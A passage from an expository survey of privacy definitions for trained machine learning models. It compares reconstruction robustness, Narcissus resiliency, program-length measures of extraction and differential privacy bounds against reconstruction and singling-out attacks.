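Reconstruction robustness compares every attack with the best fixed guess, and Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, show that this comparison can miss serious breaches. Suppose that each image in a dataset is the *Mona Lisa* with probability one half and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. An attacker who always guesses "*Mona Lisa*" will match at least one image in a dataset of ten 99.9% of the time. Another attacker extracts a citizen's photograph from the model in half of all attempts. This second attack is a serious breach, but it does not count as one under the definition because its 50% success rate is below the 99.9% baseline.

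Their alternative, Narcissus resiliency, makes each attacker their own baseline. Let $S$ be the real dataset, $T$ a fresh one from the same distribution, and $z$ the attacker's output after seeing a model trained on $S$. Write $R(S, z) = 1$ if $z$ counts as a reconstruction of something in $S$. The definition requires

$$\Pr[R(S, z) = 1] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(T, z) = 1] + \delta$$

Returning the *Mona Lisa* is not a privacy violation, because it matches both datasets equally often. Returning the citizen's photograph is a violation, because it matches $S$ half the time and $T$ almost never. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) similarly bases its limit on the probability that a freshly drawn record would be close to the attacker's particular answer.

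Like attribute advantage, Narcissus resiliency does not count an inference that works equally well on people outside the training data, so it would exclude most of the gain in the warfarin study. Cohen and colleagues show that differential privacy and protection against membership inference are special cases of their definition, and that it can also express weaker protections.

Easy baselines also matter in European data protection law, because it is concerned with singling people out, which can happen by chance without access to the data. In a dataset of 365 people, for example, the description "born on 12 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time. Under Cohen and colleagues' version of the rule, the test is whether an attacker who has seen the model can single out someone in the real dataset more often than in a fresh one.

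These definitions need a distribution to draw datasets from, but someone who attacks a finished model has one model and one training set. For this case, Cohen and colleagues compare the lengths of computer programs. An example $x$ counts as extracted if a short program $A$ can produce it from the model and no comparably short program can produce it without the model. With $K(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ on its own, the quality of the extraction is

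$$1 - \frac{|A|}{K(x)}$$

A generator counts towards the length of $A$, and one with millions of weights is far longer than a small photograph. Suppose instead that the programming language has the generator built in, that $A$ takes 1,000 bytes, and that the photograph takes 12,000 bytes without the generator and 1,500 with it. The quality then falls from 92% to 33%, because describing the photograph with the generator but without the model takes only 500 bytes more than $A$. Nobody can compute $K(x)$ exactly, and compressing the file gives only a rough estimate.

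### Which attacker a guarantee should assume

The main argument for assuming a strong attacker is that the protection then also covers every weaker one. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, add that an attacker who has planted records in the training data knows part of it. A developer also cannot find out what outsiders know, or take back a published model when those outsiders learn more.

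Ziller and colleagues reply that worst-case assumptions lead developers to add more noise than necessary, which makes models less useful. Adding privacy did reduce the accuracy of Hayes and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, from 94% without it to 89% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 62% at $\varepsilon = 1$. Ziller and colleagues also object that an attacker with a candidate list already has the target, but this is not true if the list contains possible answers instead of photographs. In Hayes and colleagues' example, a car's number plate has four digits. The attacker can list all 10,000 combinations without having seen the picture, and learning which one is right would still reveal private information.

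Kulynych and colleagues reduce some of the cost without weakening the attacker, by calculating the risk more precisely. They use the trade-off curve $f$, where $f(\alpha)$ is the smallest share of members that a membership test can miss if it wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of non-members. For singling out, attribute inference and reconstruction alike, they prove that

$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\text{baseline})$$

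If $f(0.01) = 0.95$, for example, an attacker with a baseline success rate of 1% succeeds at most 5% of the time. At the same level of risk, this bound allowed about 20% less noise than earlier methods, and the accuracy of one text classifier rose from 52% to 70%.

They also applied the formula to state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has an $\varepsilon$ of 10.6. A standard analysis allows an attacker to gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline, while theirs allows at most 52 at any baseline. For a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, they put the gain at less than 0.001 points. This seems to be a mistake, since a curve that allows 52 points at one baseline must allow at least 0.005 at this one. The choice of baseline can also make a complete disclosure look negligible, because guessing that everyone is healthy is right 99.99% of the time and even an attacker who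 identified every patient would gain only 0.01 points. For a secret with 10,000 equally likely values, a bell-shaped noise distribution with the same 52-point maximum would let the attacker's success rate rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%.

A guarantee should therefore state which secret it protects and how many possibilities the attacker has left. For a yes-or-no trait or a number plate, it is realistic to model the attacker as choosing from a list of candidates, and the strict limits are appropriate. For a whole photograph of a stranger, the diffusion attack is a better guide to current risk, although its results don't guarantee protection against a better generator. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) models a strong image prior as a shorter list of equally likely images. This is convenient, but a real generator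 makes some faces much more probable than others.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) tries to replace assumptions about what the attacker knows with measurements. Its method estimates from samples how varied the private data are, derives a limit on reconstruction under DP-SGD, and can calculate the noise needed for a desired limit. But the samples describe the population, and an attacker who knows the victim personally starts with far fewer possibilities.
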